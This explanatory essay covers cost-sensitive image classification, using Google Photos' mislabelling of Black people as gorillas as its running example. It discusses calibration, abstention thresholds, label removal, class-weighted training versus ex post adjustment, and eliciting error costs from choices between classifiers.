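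Language models that state their confidence in words have had similar trouble. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested several on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Claude Opus 4.5, the best calibrated overall, claimed at least 90 percent confidence on 20 questions and was right on 14. The gap between confidence and accuracy was widest at the high confidence levels that a rule for grave errors relies on. However, the sample is small, forecasting is harder than recognising animals, and newer models have since replaced this one.

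Forecasters of extreme events have a related problem. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) cites work showing that forecasts can pass standard calibration tests and still be unreliable for extremes. One remedy it discusses is adding a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training loss. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) instead corrects the forecast after training, using a separate sample to adjust it at and above a chosen threshold while leaving the relative probabilities below the threshold unchanged. Both methods are for quantities that can exceed a threshold, so a developer would have to adapt them to labels.

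A simpler remedy is to set the threshold by experiment instead of assuming the probabilities are accurate. Elkan suggests this for naive Bayes, an older type of classifier that usually ranks cases in the right order but tends to give probabilities that are too extreme. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* supports a similar approach to abstention, showing that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which worked well on remote-sensing images. A photo app could therefore have a very strict threshold for "gorilla" and a loose one for "tulip". But finding the right threshold for a one-in-100,000 error by experiment would again require hundreds of thousands of relevant photos.

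### The group depicted

The example so far has used one cost for every person, although the gorilla label is much worse on a photo of a Black person. Suppose the cost is 10,000 for a Black person and 100 for anyone else. The expected cost of the label is then

10,000 × *p*(Black person) + 100 × *p*(other person)

If the classifier gives "person" a probability of 0.00005, the expected cost is between 0.005 and 0.5, depending on how that probability divides between the two groups. The cost of abstaining is 0.1, so the probability of "person" alone isn't enough to determine whether the app should abstain.

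Many classifiers don't output the missing number. *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (Wired, 2018) describes a test in which reporters uploaded more than 10,000 pictures from facial-recognition research to Google Photos. Searches for "black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photographs, correctly sorted by gender but not by race. A search for "African american" returned only a picture of a grazing antelope. Google may have had good reasons for not sorting people by race, but an app that has no information about race can't apply a cost that depends on it.

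Using the higher cost for everyone solves the problem for this label, though it leaves a few more gorillas unlabelled. But group membership still matters in testing, because the developer can't detect poor calibration for one group without recording which groups the people in the photos belong to.

### Russell's proposal

Everything above assumes that somebody has supplied the costs. In his 2019 slides, Russell would instead have the algorithm treat them as uncertain. The system starts with a structured prior over loss matrices, which is a probability for each of many possible sets of costs. It labels the images that are safe to classify and answers "don't know" for others. It also gets more feedback from people through active learning, in which software selects the most informative questions. Russell's example is asking the designers whether it is worse to mistake a dog for a cat or a person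 for an animal.

In the gorilla example, suppose the system assigns a 90 percent probability that calling a person a gorilla is an ordinary error with a cost of 1, and a 10 percent probability that it is a grave error with a cost of 100,000. The average is about 10,000. For a single photo, expected cost depends only on this average, so the system behaves much as it would if the cost were specified as 10,000, and it abstains at 99 percent confidence. It can be cautious without information that the label is an insult, as long as it assigns a reasonably high probability to a grave insult. If a photo could only show one of two breeds of terrier, and no plausible set of costs makes confusing them serious, the system can label it.

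The uncertainty also gives the system a reason to ask whether the error would be ordinary or grave. If a photo has a 0.1 percent chance of showing a person and the average cost of an error is 10,000, the label has an expected cost of 10, so the system abstains at a cost of 0.1. If it asked and learned that the error was ordinary, the label would cost only 0.001, saving 0.099. If it learned that the error was grave, it would still abstain and save nothing. The expected saving is therefore 0.9 × 0.099, or about 0.089 per photo. A single question could cover a million similar photos, for an expected saving of about 89,000.

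The answer to a good question can also fill in many entries of the matrix at once, which is presumably why Russell wants the prior to have structure. If the labels include 20 kinds of people and 200 kinds of animals, one answer about people and animals bears on 4,000 entries, which makes millions of unknown costs look much more manageable.

But the proposal depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the system started with a one-in-a-million chance, instead of one in ten, that the gorilla label was a grave error. The average cost would be about 1.1, so at 99 percent probability the label would have an expected cost of 0.011, and the system would show it without asking anyone. Someone therefore has to anticipate roughly which errors would be grave. This is easy when the error confuses people with animals, but hard for demeaning pairings such as "costume" on wedding clothes. Russell sketches the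 idea in a few sentences and one slide, without an experiment, so it is hard to say how well it would work. It would also have the calibration problem, because uncertainty about costs does not correct a wrong probability.

### Removing the label

Russell notes that by early 2018, Google refused to classify even a very clear image of a gorilla with two babies, and instead displayed the message "Hmm . . . not seeing this clearly yet." Russell's system would abstain only when the classification was uncertain.

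Removing the label "gorilla" has the same effect as assigning an infinite cost to applying it to a person. If that error costs *K* and abstaining costs 0.1, the app may show the label only when the probability of a person is below 0.1/*K*. This threshold approaches zero as *K* grows. The standard formula for turning a network's raw scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, so with an infinite cost the app never shows the label.

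A finite cost can also lead a developer to remove the label. If no photo gets a reliable probability below one in 100,000 for "person", the rule in the example leaves every gorilla unlabelled. And if nobody has any use for the label, a blank is at least as good as "gorilla" whatever the photo shows, so even a small cost for the insult rules the label out. Removal is attractive in practice because it requires no calibration.

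Wired tested the block in 2018 with 40,000 images, including many of animals. Google Photos found pandas and poodles but returned "no results" for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". Searches for "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" worked well, and users could find capuchins and colobus monkeys if they left out the word "monkey". The reporters also uploaded 20 photos of chimpanzees and gorillas, and some of these appeared in searches for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo". A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked "gorilla" in searches and image tags after the 2015 incident, and that "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" were also blocked.

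In 2023 The New York Times tested four photo services with 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, and it now missed baboons and orangutans as well. Apple Photos also failed on most primates, and returned a result for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Both services found lemurs, which are more distant relatives of humans. Amazon Photos returned a range of primates for a gorilla search. Microsoft OneDrive found no animals at all, so its failure on gorillas isn't evidence of a block.

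A failed search could mean that the software can't recognise a gorilla or that it has been blocked from naming one. Google's app had fairly clearly been blocked. A company spokesman, Michael Marconi, told the newspaper that Google had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". The newspaper also tried Google Lens, a separate tool that searches the web with a photo. Lens suggested a breed for a dog but gave no name for a gorilla. It did display pictures of other gorillas, so it evidently recognised the animal.

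Apple declined to comment, but an older complaint suggests that it, too, blocked the search term without removing the software's ability to recognize monkeys. In *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), an iPhone user wrote on the company's support forum that a search for "monkey" failed while a search for "animals" brought up the monkeys. If so, blocking "monkey" would give limited protection, because it is also demeaning for a person's portrait to turn up under "animals". In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), a photographer describes how Apple's software mistook his grandmother for a dog in a black-and-white portrait of her wearing a white headscarf, with her eyes closed and her hand against her head. He thinks his artistic choices probably confused the software. Blocking primate labels would not have prevented that error, and a company could hardly block "dog" as well,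 because people search for photos of their dogs.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thinner, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 44-image test. Museum of Failure's undated page *Google PHOTOS* describes the gorilla block as still in place nearly a decade after the incident. By then Google had added Ask Photos, a conversational search that uses its Gemini model. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports complaints that Ask Photos often struggles with simple tasks such as finding a picture of a monkey at the zoo. The old block could explain this, but so could poor search, since the same users complained that Ask Photos also failed to find text in images.

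Google still blocks some words for reasons unrelated to dignity. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports that Ask Photos refused searches for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints" in August 2026. A user found that the classic search returned nothing either, although "hemp" brought up the expected pictures and "beer" worked normally. The outlet guesses that Gemini's safety filters treated a search of private photos like a request to a chatbot. Whatever the cause, a word block stops only the words on its list, as in 2018, when users could find photos by searching for "colobus" but not "colobus monkey".

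### Whether removal was a good decision

Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while". She told The New York Times that one has to weigh how often anyone needs to label a gorilla against the harm of perpetuating stereotypes, and that the benefits don't outweigh the harm. Marconi made the same comparison on Google's behalf.

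In the example, a correct "gorilla" label is worth 0.1 more than a blank and an insult costs 10,000, so the app would have to label 100,000 gorillas correctly for each person it insulted to break even. If a service held a billion photos of people and made the mistake once in ten million, it would need ten million correctly labelled gorilla photos to offset the 100 insults, and few people photograph gorillas. Removing the label would still be the better choice if the cost of the insult were considerably lower, so the case for removal is fairly robust to disagreement about the numbers.

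Removing this label takes a useful function away from users, but the loss is modest: someone who photographed apes at a zoo has to scroll to find the pictures. The trade-off is different for labels that people use often, such as "dog", and for labels whose removal erases a group, such as those for religious clothing. Google's block also expanded well beyond the original error to cover nearly every primate, and each added word took away more function while preventing fewer insults.

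The more serious objection is that removal leaves the model unchanged. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist who studies image recognition, asked how people can trust such software in other settings if the companies don't solve the problem. A home-security camera or a car may depend on similar recognition, and confusing people with animals there can cause harm beyond insult. Google said it had improved its technology with more diverse images. Ordóñez speculated that Google and Apple might by then be able to tell people from other primates but feared for their reputations if they got it wrong again. Outsiders can't check because of the block, and The New York Times observed that Google never let users judge its efforts. Alciné told the newspaper that he would never have faith in this technology.

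This objection is mostly about what a company does after it removes a label, since the company can still improve the model. Google could keep computing the "gorilla" probability without displaying it, run the model on photos that people have agreed to share for testing, and count how often it would have labeled a person a gorilla. If Google published that count by skin tone, outsiders could see whether the model had improved, even if the label never came back.

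## Putting unequal costs into training

The rule of least expected cost changes what an app displays but not the classifier behind it. Many developers instead write the costs into the training, hoping that a loss that penalises grave errors more heavily will make the classifier better at avoiding them. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) call this hope the "aligned learning premise". They found that it failed in both applications they tested.

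Some ways of putting costs into training can penalise one particular confusion, such as labelling a person "gorilla", while others can only penalise all errors on a class.

### Class weights

The simplest method multiplies the cross-entropy by a weight that depends on the true class:

loss = −*w*(true class) × ln *p*(true class)

Suppose "person" has a weight of 100, and the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to "person" for a photo of a person. The loss is then 91.6 instead of 0.916, whether the other 0.6 went to "statue" or to "gorilla". A class weight therefore penalises every error on photos of people and can't single out the insulting one.

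Weights also change what the outputs mean. According to a formula in *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026), the weighted loss is lowest when the output for each class equals that class's share of the total weight. Suppose 1 percent of the photos with a certain look show people and 99 percent show gorillas. If people have a weight of 100 and gorillas a weight of 1, the best output for "person" is 100/(100 + 99), or about 50.3 percent, so the app would show "person". The rule of least expected cost gives the same answer if calling a person a gorilla costs 100 and the reverse costs 1, so with two classes, class weights can replace a cost matrix.

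A third class, such as statues, causes trouble. If 5 percent of the photos with a certain look show people and 95 percent show statues, the best output for "person" is 84 percent. The app would label all of these photos "person", although mistaking a person for a statue is fairly harmless. The developer could lower the weight of gorilla photos to 0.01 instead, which does not affect the choice between "person" and "statue". But this makes the label "gorilla" rarer on every kind of photo. The app would label many gorillas "chimpanzee", and that label is just as demeaning on a portrait, so every primate would need a low weight.

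Developers often use weights to make up for rare classes, not to express costs. *Multilingual Polarization Detection Using Transformer-Based Models with Class Weighting and Threshold Tuning* (2026) sets each label's weight by dividing the number of texts without the label by the number with it. The weights for English run from 1.73 for political polarization to 41.95 for polarization about gender and sexuality. A photo app that weighted classes by rarity would probably give photos of people a low weight because users take so many of them, although the cost of insulting people calls for a high one.

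Even developers who train with weights often correct the outputs afterwards. The polarization researchers searched for the best threshold for each label after training, which raised their main score by 0.87 to 5.98 points. *HyQ-LC* (2026), which classifies astronomical objects by their changing brightness, trains with weights and then subtracts a multiple of ln *w* from each class's raw score. A multiple of 1 cancels the weights completely, and 0 leaves them in place. The researchers choose whichever of five multiples works best on held-out data.

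### Resampling and relabelling

A developer can get much the same effect as weighting by changing how often each example appears in the training data. Zadrozny, Langford and Abe (2003) proposed a method called costing, which keeps each example with a probability proportional to the cost of misclassifying it and trains a classifier on the examples that remain. It repeats this with fresh samples and combines the classifiers. They reported excellent predictions on two public datasets with much less computation than other methods.

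Costing doesn't suit extreme cost ratios. If errors on photos of people cost 10,000 times as much as errors on photos of gorillas, the method keeps one gorilla photo in 10,000. From a class of 5,000 images, the size Google used in 2013, it would keep half a photo on average. Copying each photo of a person 10,000 times would avoid this loss, but the copies add no new information. Drummond and Holte (2003), in *C4.5, Class Imbalance, and Cost Sensitivity*, tested both approaches with a popular decision-tree program. Copying examples often made little difference when they changed the costs, and discarding examples worked better.

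Early researchers doubted that any of this improves what a classifier learns. Elkan argued that changing the balance of examples has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, compared resampling, moving the decision threshold and adjusting the cost matrix in one domain. All three produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, which plots the share of true cases caught against the false-alarm rate. In that domain, each method traded one kind of error for the other without making the classifier better at telling the classes apart.

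Like class weights, simple resampling can't target one particular confusion. A variant by Xia and colleagues (2009), which Autor and colleagues describe, can do so by repeating the same photo under several labels, with frequencies that depend on the costs. In effect, a photo of a person might appear 100 times as "person", 99 times as "statue" and never as "gorilla". This makes the training set much larger and more repetitive.

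Pedro Domingos's MetaCost (1999) changes the labels of the training examples instead of their number. The developer trains several classifiers on random resamples of the data and averages their probabilities for each training photo. Each photo then gets the label with the least expected cost, whatever its original label was, and the developer trains a final classifier on the relabelled photos. According to the software guide *Metacost*, the results should resemble those of applying the expected-cost rule directly to the averaged probabilities. The single final classifier is faster than the original set and may be easier to interpret.

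MetaCost uses the whole cost matrix, so it can penalise one particular confusion. But with costs of 10,000 to 1, it relabels as "person" any gorilla photo in the training data whose estimated chance of showing a person is more than about one in 10,000. If the estimates never get that low, every gorilla photo loses its label and the final classifier can't output "gorilla". Changing the costs also means retraining the final classifier, which is a drawback when the costs depend on changing attitudes.

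### Losses with a full cost matrix

Often, no set of class weights can represent a cost matrix. Some researchers weight each true class by the sum of its error costs. If calling a person a gorilla costs 100 and calling a person a statue costs 1, "person" gets a weight of 101, which applies equally to both errors. Zhou and Liu (2010) instead require the weights of any two classes to have the same ratio as the costs of confusing them in each direction. For "person" and "gorilla" that ratio is 100 to 1. If all other errors cost 1, "person" and "statue" need equal weights, and so do "statue" and "gorilla". But then "person" and "gorilla" would have equal weights too, so no set of class weights meets the requirement.

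Autor and colleagues describe a loss that keeps the whole table. It assigns a utility *u*(*i*, *j*) to giving label *i* when the truth is *j*, and includes a term for every label instead of only the correct one:

loss = −Σ *u*(*i*, *j*) × ln *p*(*i*)

They prove that the best outputs are proportional to the labels' expected utilities, so the top label is the one with the highest expected utility. A developer can convert costs to utilities by subtracting each cost from the highest cost. In the example, the utilities for a photo of a person are 100 for "person", 99 for "statue" and 0 for "gorilla".

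This loss can target one confusion, but it barely separates a correct label from a mild mistake. On an unmistakable photo of a person, the best outputs are 50.3 percent for "person", 49.7 percent for "statue" and zero for "gorilla". If the cost of the "gorilla" error were 10,000 instead of 100, the gap between "person" and "statue" would shrink to about 0.005 percentage points. A network never fits its targets exactly, so it would probably mislabel many people as statues.

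Dvora, Haba and Singer (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications*, keep a full-sized term for the correct class and add a penalty for each wrong one:

loss = −*c*(*m*, *m*) × ln *p*(*m*) − Σ *c*(*m*, *i*) × ln(1 − *p*(*i*))

Here *m* is the true class and the sum runs over the wrong labels. They scale the costs so that the highest is 1 and give the correct class a value of 1. Suppose again that a photo of a person gets 0.4 for "person" and 0.6 for one wrong label. With costs of 100 and 1 before scaling, the loss is 1.83 if the wrong label is "gorilla" and 0.93 if it is "statue". Plain cross-entropy gives 0.916 for both. The loss now depends on the wrong label, but it is only about twice as high for the insult, even though the insult's cost in the matrix is 100 times as high.

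The loss also has the useful side effect of moving some probability from a grave error to a mild one. If the model puts 0.6 on "gorilla" and a little probability on "statue", a training step raises the scores for both "person" and "statue", whereas plain cross-entropy would push "statue" down. Dvora and colleagues designed the method for medical grades, such as stages of diabetic eye disease, where missing a severe case is worse than overstating a mild one. They report lower error costs and better calibration than rival methods for ordered grades. The costs in their illustration run from 4 to 20, a much narrower range than a photo app would need.

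*Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) also reports that adding a cost matrix to the training of a small network lowered the cost of its errors. Ordinary evidential networks, which estimate how much evidence they have for each class, did worse than that network. A risk-aware version, which turns the evidence into probabilities meant for making decisions, cut the cost by at least a further 55 percent on handwritten digits and 38 percent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes.

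### Hierarchies of classes

Filling in a large cost matrix is laborious, so some researchers derive the costs from a tree of categories. If the tree puts dogs closer to cats than to lorries, confusing a dog with a lorry counts as a worse mistake than confusing it with a cat. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) proposed two losses that use such a tree.

Their hierarchical cross-entropy splits the probability of a class into a chain of choices, such as animal or object, then mammal or bird, then dog or cat. It weights the logarithm of each choice:

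loss = −Σ *λ* × ln *p*(branch | parent branch), with *λ* = e^(−*αh*)

Here *h* is the depth of the branch, so errors in the finer distinctions get less weight. A higher *α* makes the weights fall faster. At *α* = 0.5, each step down the tree multiplies the weight by about 0.61.

Their other method, soft labels, replaces the single correct answer with a target probability for each label. The target is proportional to e^(−*βd*), where *d* is the label's distance from the true class in the tree. Suppose "gorilla" is at a distance of 0.25 from "person", "statue" is at a distance of 1, and *β* is 4, the lowest value they report using. The target for a photo of a person is then 72 percent "person", 27 percent "gorilla" and 1 percent "statue". In a biological tree, where humans and gorillas belong to the same family, this method would train the classifier to give the demeaning label a substantial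 probability on every photo of a person.

A developer could draw a different tree, with people on a branch far from all animals. That would raise the penalty for confusing a person with any animal, which is roughly what the gorilla case requires. But when Bertinetto and colleagues randomly shuffled the classes in their tree, their measures of mistake severity became much worse, and they concluded that properties of the data may limit which relationships a developer can impose. Closely related classes tend to look alike, so a natural tree roughly matches visual similarity. A tree that places people far from gorillas would conflict with their strong visual resemblance.

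The gains were modest even with natural trees. On a set of 608 classes, hierarchical cross-entropy with *α* at 0.5 lowered the average severity of a mistake from 6.97 to 6.58 (measured in levels of the tree), but raised the error rate from 31.6 to 37.2 percent. Averaged over all photos, with correctly classified photos counted as zero, severity rose from 2.20 to 2.45. Milder settings had little effect on either accuracy or severity.

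Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, explain that models trained on hierarchies make about as many severe mistakes as ordinary models but many more mild ones, which lowers the average severity. For example, a classifier that makes 10 mistakes of severity 10 and 10 of severity 1 has an average severity of 5.5. If it makes 20 more mistakes of severity 1, the average falls to 3.25, although nothing has improved. A developer worried about insults needs the model to make fewer severe mistakes.

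Training on hierarchies also made the models' confidence less accurate. On the same 608 classes, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.6 percentage points for plain cross-entropy and 57 for soft labels with *β* at 4. A standard recalibration reduced the latter to 11. Karthik and colleagues got better rankings of the classes by training with plain cross-entropy and then applying the expected-cost rule. However, they prove that with costs taken from a tree, the rule never overturns a label with a probability above 50 percent, so it hardly changed the top labels. The proof depends on tree costs being the same in both directions. It doesn't apply when the cost is 10,000 in one direction and 1 in the other, so the rule can then reject "gorilla" at 99 percent.

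### Why weights fade in large networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that class weights can lose their effect as training continues. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but after enough of the 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect.

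By then, changing the weights affected the predicted labels about as little as changing the random starting values. The 17 differently weighted models were each a majority vote of nine runs, and on an average test image, 82 percent of them agreed on the label. Among single runs that differed only in their random starting values, 78 percent agreed.

This happens because large networks can usually classify every training example correctly, which means the data are separable. Weights affect which errors a network makes when it can't avoid them all, but a network that makes no errors on its training data has no such choice to make. It can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. If the correct class leads by *s* in raw score, the loss is roughly e^(−*s*), and multiplying it by 256 has the same effect as shortening the lead by ln 256, or about 5.5. Even a weight of 10,000 shortens the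 lead by only 9.2. The leads keep growing as training continues, so these fixed reductions matter less and less.

Xu, Ye and Ruan later showed, in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), that for simple linear models on separable data, weights change how fast training approaches its final boundary but not where that boundary lies. That approach can be very slow, because the bound they prove shrinks with the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the bound means squaring that number, for example from a thousand to a million. When the data aren't separable, weights also affect the final result.

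Weights may therefore still work in ordinary use, where developers stop training much earlier. Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, a language model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four passes. With the more extreme weights, the share of each answer took more than 100 passes to settle. A few passes would leave much of the weights' effect in place, but the effect would then depend on when the developer stops.

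L2 regularisation, which penalises large internal numbers, partly restored the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton find the remedy unsatisfying because how strongly the weights act then depends on an unrelated setting. A developer who decides that an insult is 100 times as bad as an ordinary error can't tell what ratio the trained network will reflect. Discarding examples did change the networks' predictions, so Byrd and Lipton suggest it as an alternative when there is plenty of data.

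*Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) notes that class-weighted cross-entropy often has minimal effect on easily separable data. It also criticizes newer losses that shift each class's raw score during training, because at most settings they don't reliably lead to the best decisions even in theory. A developer can also shift the scores after training. As *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) points out, this moves the boundary between classes without changing what the network has learned, so it works only as well as the network's scores allow. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) found no newer method that consistently beat plain cross-entropy on real data.

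### Weighted training against ex post adjustment

Autor and colleagues tested whether weights help even when they do have an effect. In their main example, missing a case of pneumonia on a chest X-ray is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. One group of networks trained with a weight of 99 on pneumonia. The other trained with plain cross-entropy, and the researchers then applied the weights to its probabilities. This is ex post adjustment, and the formula is the one for the best weighted output:

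adjusted *p*(*k*) = *w*(*k*) × *p*(*k*) / Σ *w*(*j*) × *p*(*j*)

For example, a pneumonia probability of 5 percent becomes 4.95/(4.95 + 0.95), or about 84 percent.

The X-ray networks had 121 layers and used 91,324 images, each with a single diagnosis or none. For photos, the researchers fine-tuned a vision transformer, a more recent kind of network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. There they put the extra weight on the hardest class, cats in one set and maple trees in the other. They ran each version five times and scored both methods on the weighted loss, the very quantity that weighted training tries to minimise. They also scored the final decisions, counting correct answers by their weights. The table gives the averages:

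| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, ex post adjustment | Decision score, weighted training | Decision score, ex post adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
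| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Ex post adjustment had the lower loss in every row. Except for infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. In a further X-ray test with weights based on rarity, adjustment again had the lower loss, at 0.696 compared with 0.723 for weighted training. For pneumonia, adjustment had the lower loss after every pass through the data, so that result doesn't depend on when training stopped.

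Fading weights can't explain this, because the best X-ray results came within the first ten passes. Autor and colleagues argue that the loss determines both which answer a model gives when it is uncertain and how much it gains by becoming less uncertain. They call these choosing and learning. Heavy weights lead to the right choices but weaken the incentive to learn, because better knowledge reduces the loss by less.

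A calculation with their formulas shows how large the effect can be. For X-rays with an even chance of pneumonia, a network that can't tell the sick from the healthy has an average loss of 0.693 under plain cross-entropy, and learning to tell them apart could eliminate that loss. With weights of 99 to 1, scaled so that they still average 1, the same network does best by giving every one of these X-rays a 99 percent probability of pneumonia, and its average loss is only 0.056. Because the network can remove most of the loss by calling nearly everything pneumonia, training does much less to improve the features that distinguish the disease.

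Autor and colleagues stress that this is an "as if" model, because a network doesn't learn probabilities and then choose an answer in separate steps. They also consider a rival explanation from statistics, that unweighted estimates are more precise when the noise is even. If that were the reason, unweighted training should do better even without adjustment, but in the pneumonia test weighted training clearly beat the unadjusted probabilities. A developer who can't adjust the outputs, perhaps because other software just displays the top label, may therefore still be better off with weights.

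### Limits of the result

The decisions improved much less than the loss did. For cats, the loss fell by 27 percent while the decision score rose from 0.988 to 0.989, and for two of the lung and heart conditions the decisions did not improve. Such a difference would hardly matter in an app that only displays labels. The experiments didn't include abstention, for which the quality of the probabilities matters more.

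Even the pneumonia result is based on few patients. The disease appears in about 0.3 percent of the training images, so the test set probably contained only about 55 cases. Autor and colleagues warn that the decision score depends heavily on single images of a rare class. They used standard training settings for both methods, and tuning them for the weighted loss might have narrowed the gap. In earlier work with only two classes, they found a similar effect, but it was too small to matter much in practice.

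All the weights in these tests applied to whole classes, so a weight on pneumonia penalises every way of missing it, just as a weight on "person" penalises labelling a person "statue" as well as "gorilla". The theory covers a full cost matrix, which the experiments didn't test. The flattened outputs in the statue example suggest that a full matrix could weaken learning more, though nobody seems to have measured this.

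In theory, the incentive also reverses at very small probabilities, which may matter for grave errors. If a photo has a one in 100,000 chance of showing a person, and people have a weight of 99, resolving the doubt reduces the loss by about 25 percent more with weights than without. Autor and colleagues note this reversal and allow that weighted training might be best where "initial learning is very easy". Telling people from gorillas may be such a task, since a classifier gets nearly all of these photos right and the remaining danger lies in very small probabilities. For a photo app, an experiment on rare confusions between classes that are easy to tell apart would be more informative than another test on pneumonia.

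Ex post adjustment also needs a separate probability for each group whose members would suffer a different harm, but a plain classifier gives only one probability for "person". Weighted training can avoid this problem because photos of the same class may have different weights. Suppose that photos of Black people have a weight of 10,000, photos of other people 100 and photos of gorillas 1. For photos that have a 0.00005 chance of showing a person and otherwise show gorillas, the best output for "person" is about 33 percent if the people among them are Black and 0.5 percent if they aren't. The app could then use this output to decide when to abstain, without outputting anyone's race.

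The developer would still need to know which group each person in the training photos belongs to, and the network would still be estimating group membership from appearance, only less visibly. Weights of 10,000 could also weaken learning far more than weights of 99. The alternative is to train an unweighted network with separate classes for each group and adjust its output afterwards. This keeps the learning intact but makes the app compute a probability of race for every portrait. Autor and colleagues don't test either option, and they leave fairness and changes in the data to future work. They cite fairness research in which training an unconstrained predictor and then balancing outcomes between groups works better, but this balancing generally requires knowing group membership too.

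No direct reply to or replication of *Misaligned by Design* seems to have appeared by late 2026. The paper's main practical advice agrees with Elkan's from 2001 and with Karthik and colleagues' results on hierarchies, which makes it easier to trust despite the small number of tests. Autor and colleagues also cite a 2022 comparison by Vanderschueren and colleagues, which found that including costs in the decisions mattered more than the stage at which they were included.

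For an app with a fixed list of labels, plain training followed by adjustment is therefore the better default. It can penalise one specific confusion between labels, because the expected-cost rule works with any cost matrix, and a developer can change the costs without retraining the model. A developer who already has a class-weighted model can often recover ordinary probabilities by dividing each output by its class weight and rescaling, although this can't restore anything the network failed to learn.

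## Inferring costs from choices between classifiers

The expected-cost rule and weighted training both need numerical costs, which people find hard to name. Nearly everyone would agree that calling a person a gorilla is worse than calling a gorilla a person, but few could say whether it is 50 times as bad or 10,000 times. In *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019) note that people's absolute judgements are often inaccurate. Their method, metric elicitation, infers a person's implicit costs from their choices between classifiers. The person sees the results of two classifiers, says which is better, and then compares another pair.

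### From a favourite classifier to a cost ratio

The method assumes that the person, called the oracle, has a cost function that assigns a total cost to every confusion matrix. In the simplest version the function is linear, so the thousandth insult adds as much cost as the first. With two classes, the only unknown is the ratio between the costs of the two errors.

Many of the confusion matrices a questioner could invent describe classifiers that nobody can build, so Hiranandani and colleagues work out which matrices are achievable. Each classifier is a point on a chart, with the share of photos correctly labelled "person" on one axis and the share correctly labelled "gorilla" on the other. A perfect classifier would be in the top right corner, but no classifier can achieve this. The achievable points fill a lens-shaped region whose two tips are the classifiers that label everything "person"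 and everything "gorilla".

Anyone who prefers correct labels to wrong ones has a favourite classifier on the upper edge of the lens. Each classifier on that edge shows "person" whenever the probability of a person is at least some threshold *t*. At *t* = 0, it labels every photo "person" and insults nobody. As *t* rises, it labels more gorillas correctly but insults more people, and the total cost falls to a single lowest point and then rises. For someone who thinks an insult is *K* times as bad as the reverse error, the expected-cost rule puts that point at *t* = 1/(*K* + 1). Finding their favourite threshold therefore gives *K* = (1 − *t*)/*t*.

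### A search for a ratio of 50 to 1

Because the cost has only one low point, the questioner can find it by binary search, which halves the range of possible thresholds in each round. They divide the range into quarters and ask the person to compare classifiers at neighbouring marks. Each answer shows whether cost rises or falls between two marks, and the low point can't lie above a pair where it rises or below a pair where it falls.

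The search below is for someone whose true ratio is 50 to 1, so the best threshold is 1/51, or 0.0196. The error counts come from an artificial dataset in the 2019 paper, treated here as 10,000 photos, half of people and half of gorillas. Each option lists the number of people called gorillas, then the number of gorillas called people.

| Question | Option A | Option B | Choice | Range for the threshold |
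|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 5,000 | 281 and 1,380 | A | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 and 5,000 | 127 and 2,073 | A | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 and 5,000 | 58 and 2,766 | A | 0 to 0.125 |
| 4 | 0 and 5,000 | 25 and 3,459 | B | no change yet |
| 5 | 25 and 3,459 | 58 and 2,766 | A | 0 to 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0 and 5,000 | 9 and 4,152 | B | no change yet |
| 7 | 9 and 4,152 | 25 and 3,459 | A | 0 to 0.0313 |
| 8 | 0 and 5,000 | 1 and 4,845 | B | no change yet |
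| 9 | 1 and 4,845 | 9 and 4,152 | B | no change yet |
| 10 | 9 and 4,152 | 17 and 3,747 | B | 0.0156 to 0.0313 |
| 11 | 9 and 4,152 | 13 and 3,929 | B | no change yet |
| 12 | 13 and 3,929 | 17 and 3,747 | A | 0.0156 to 0.0234 |

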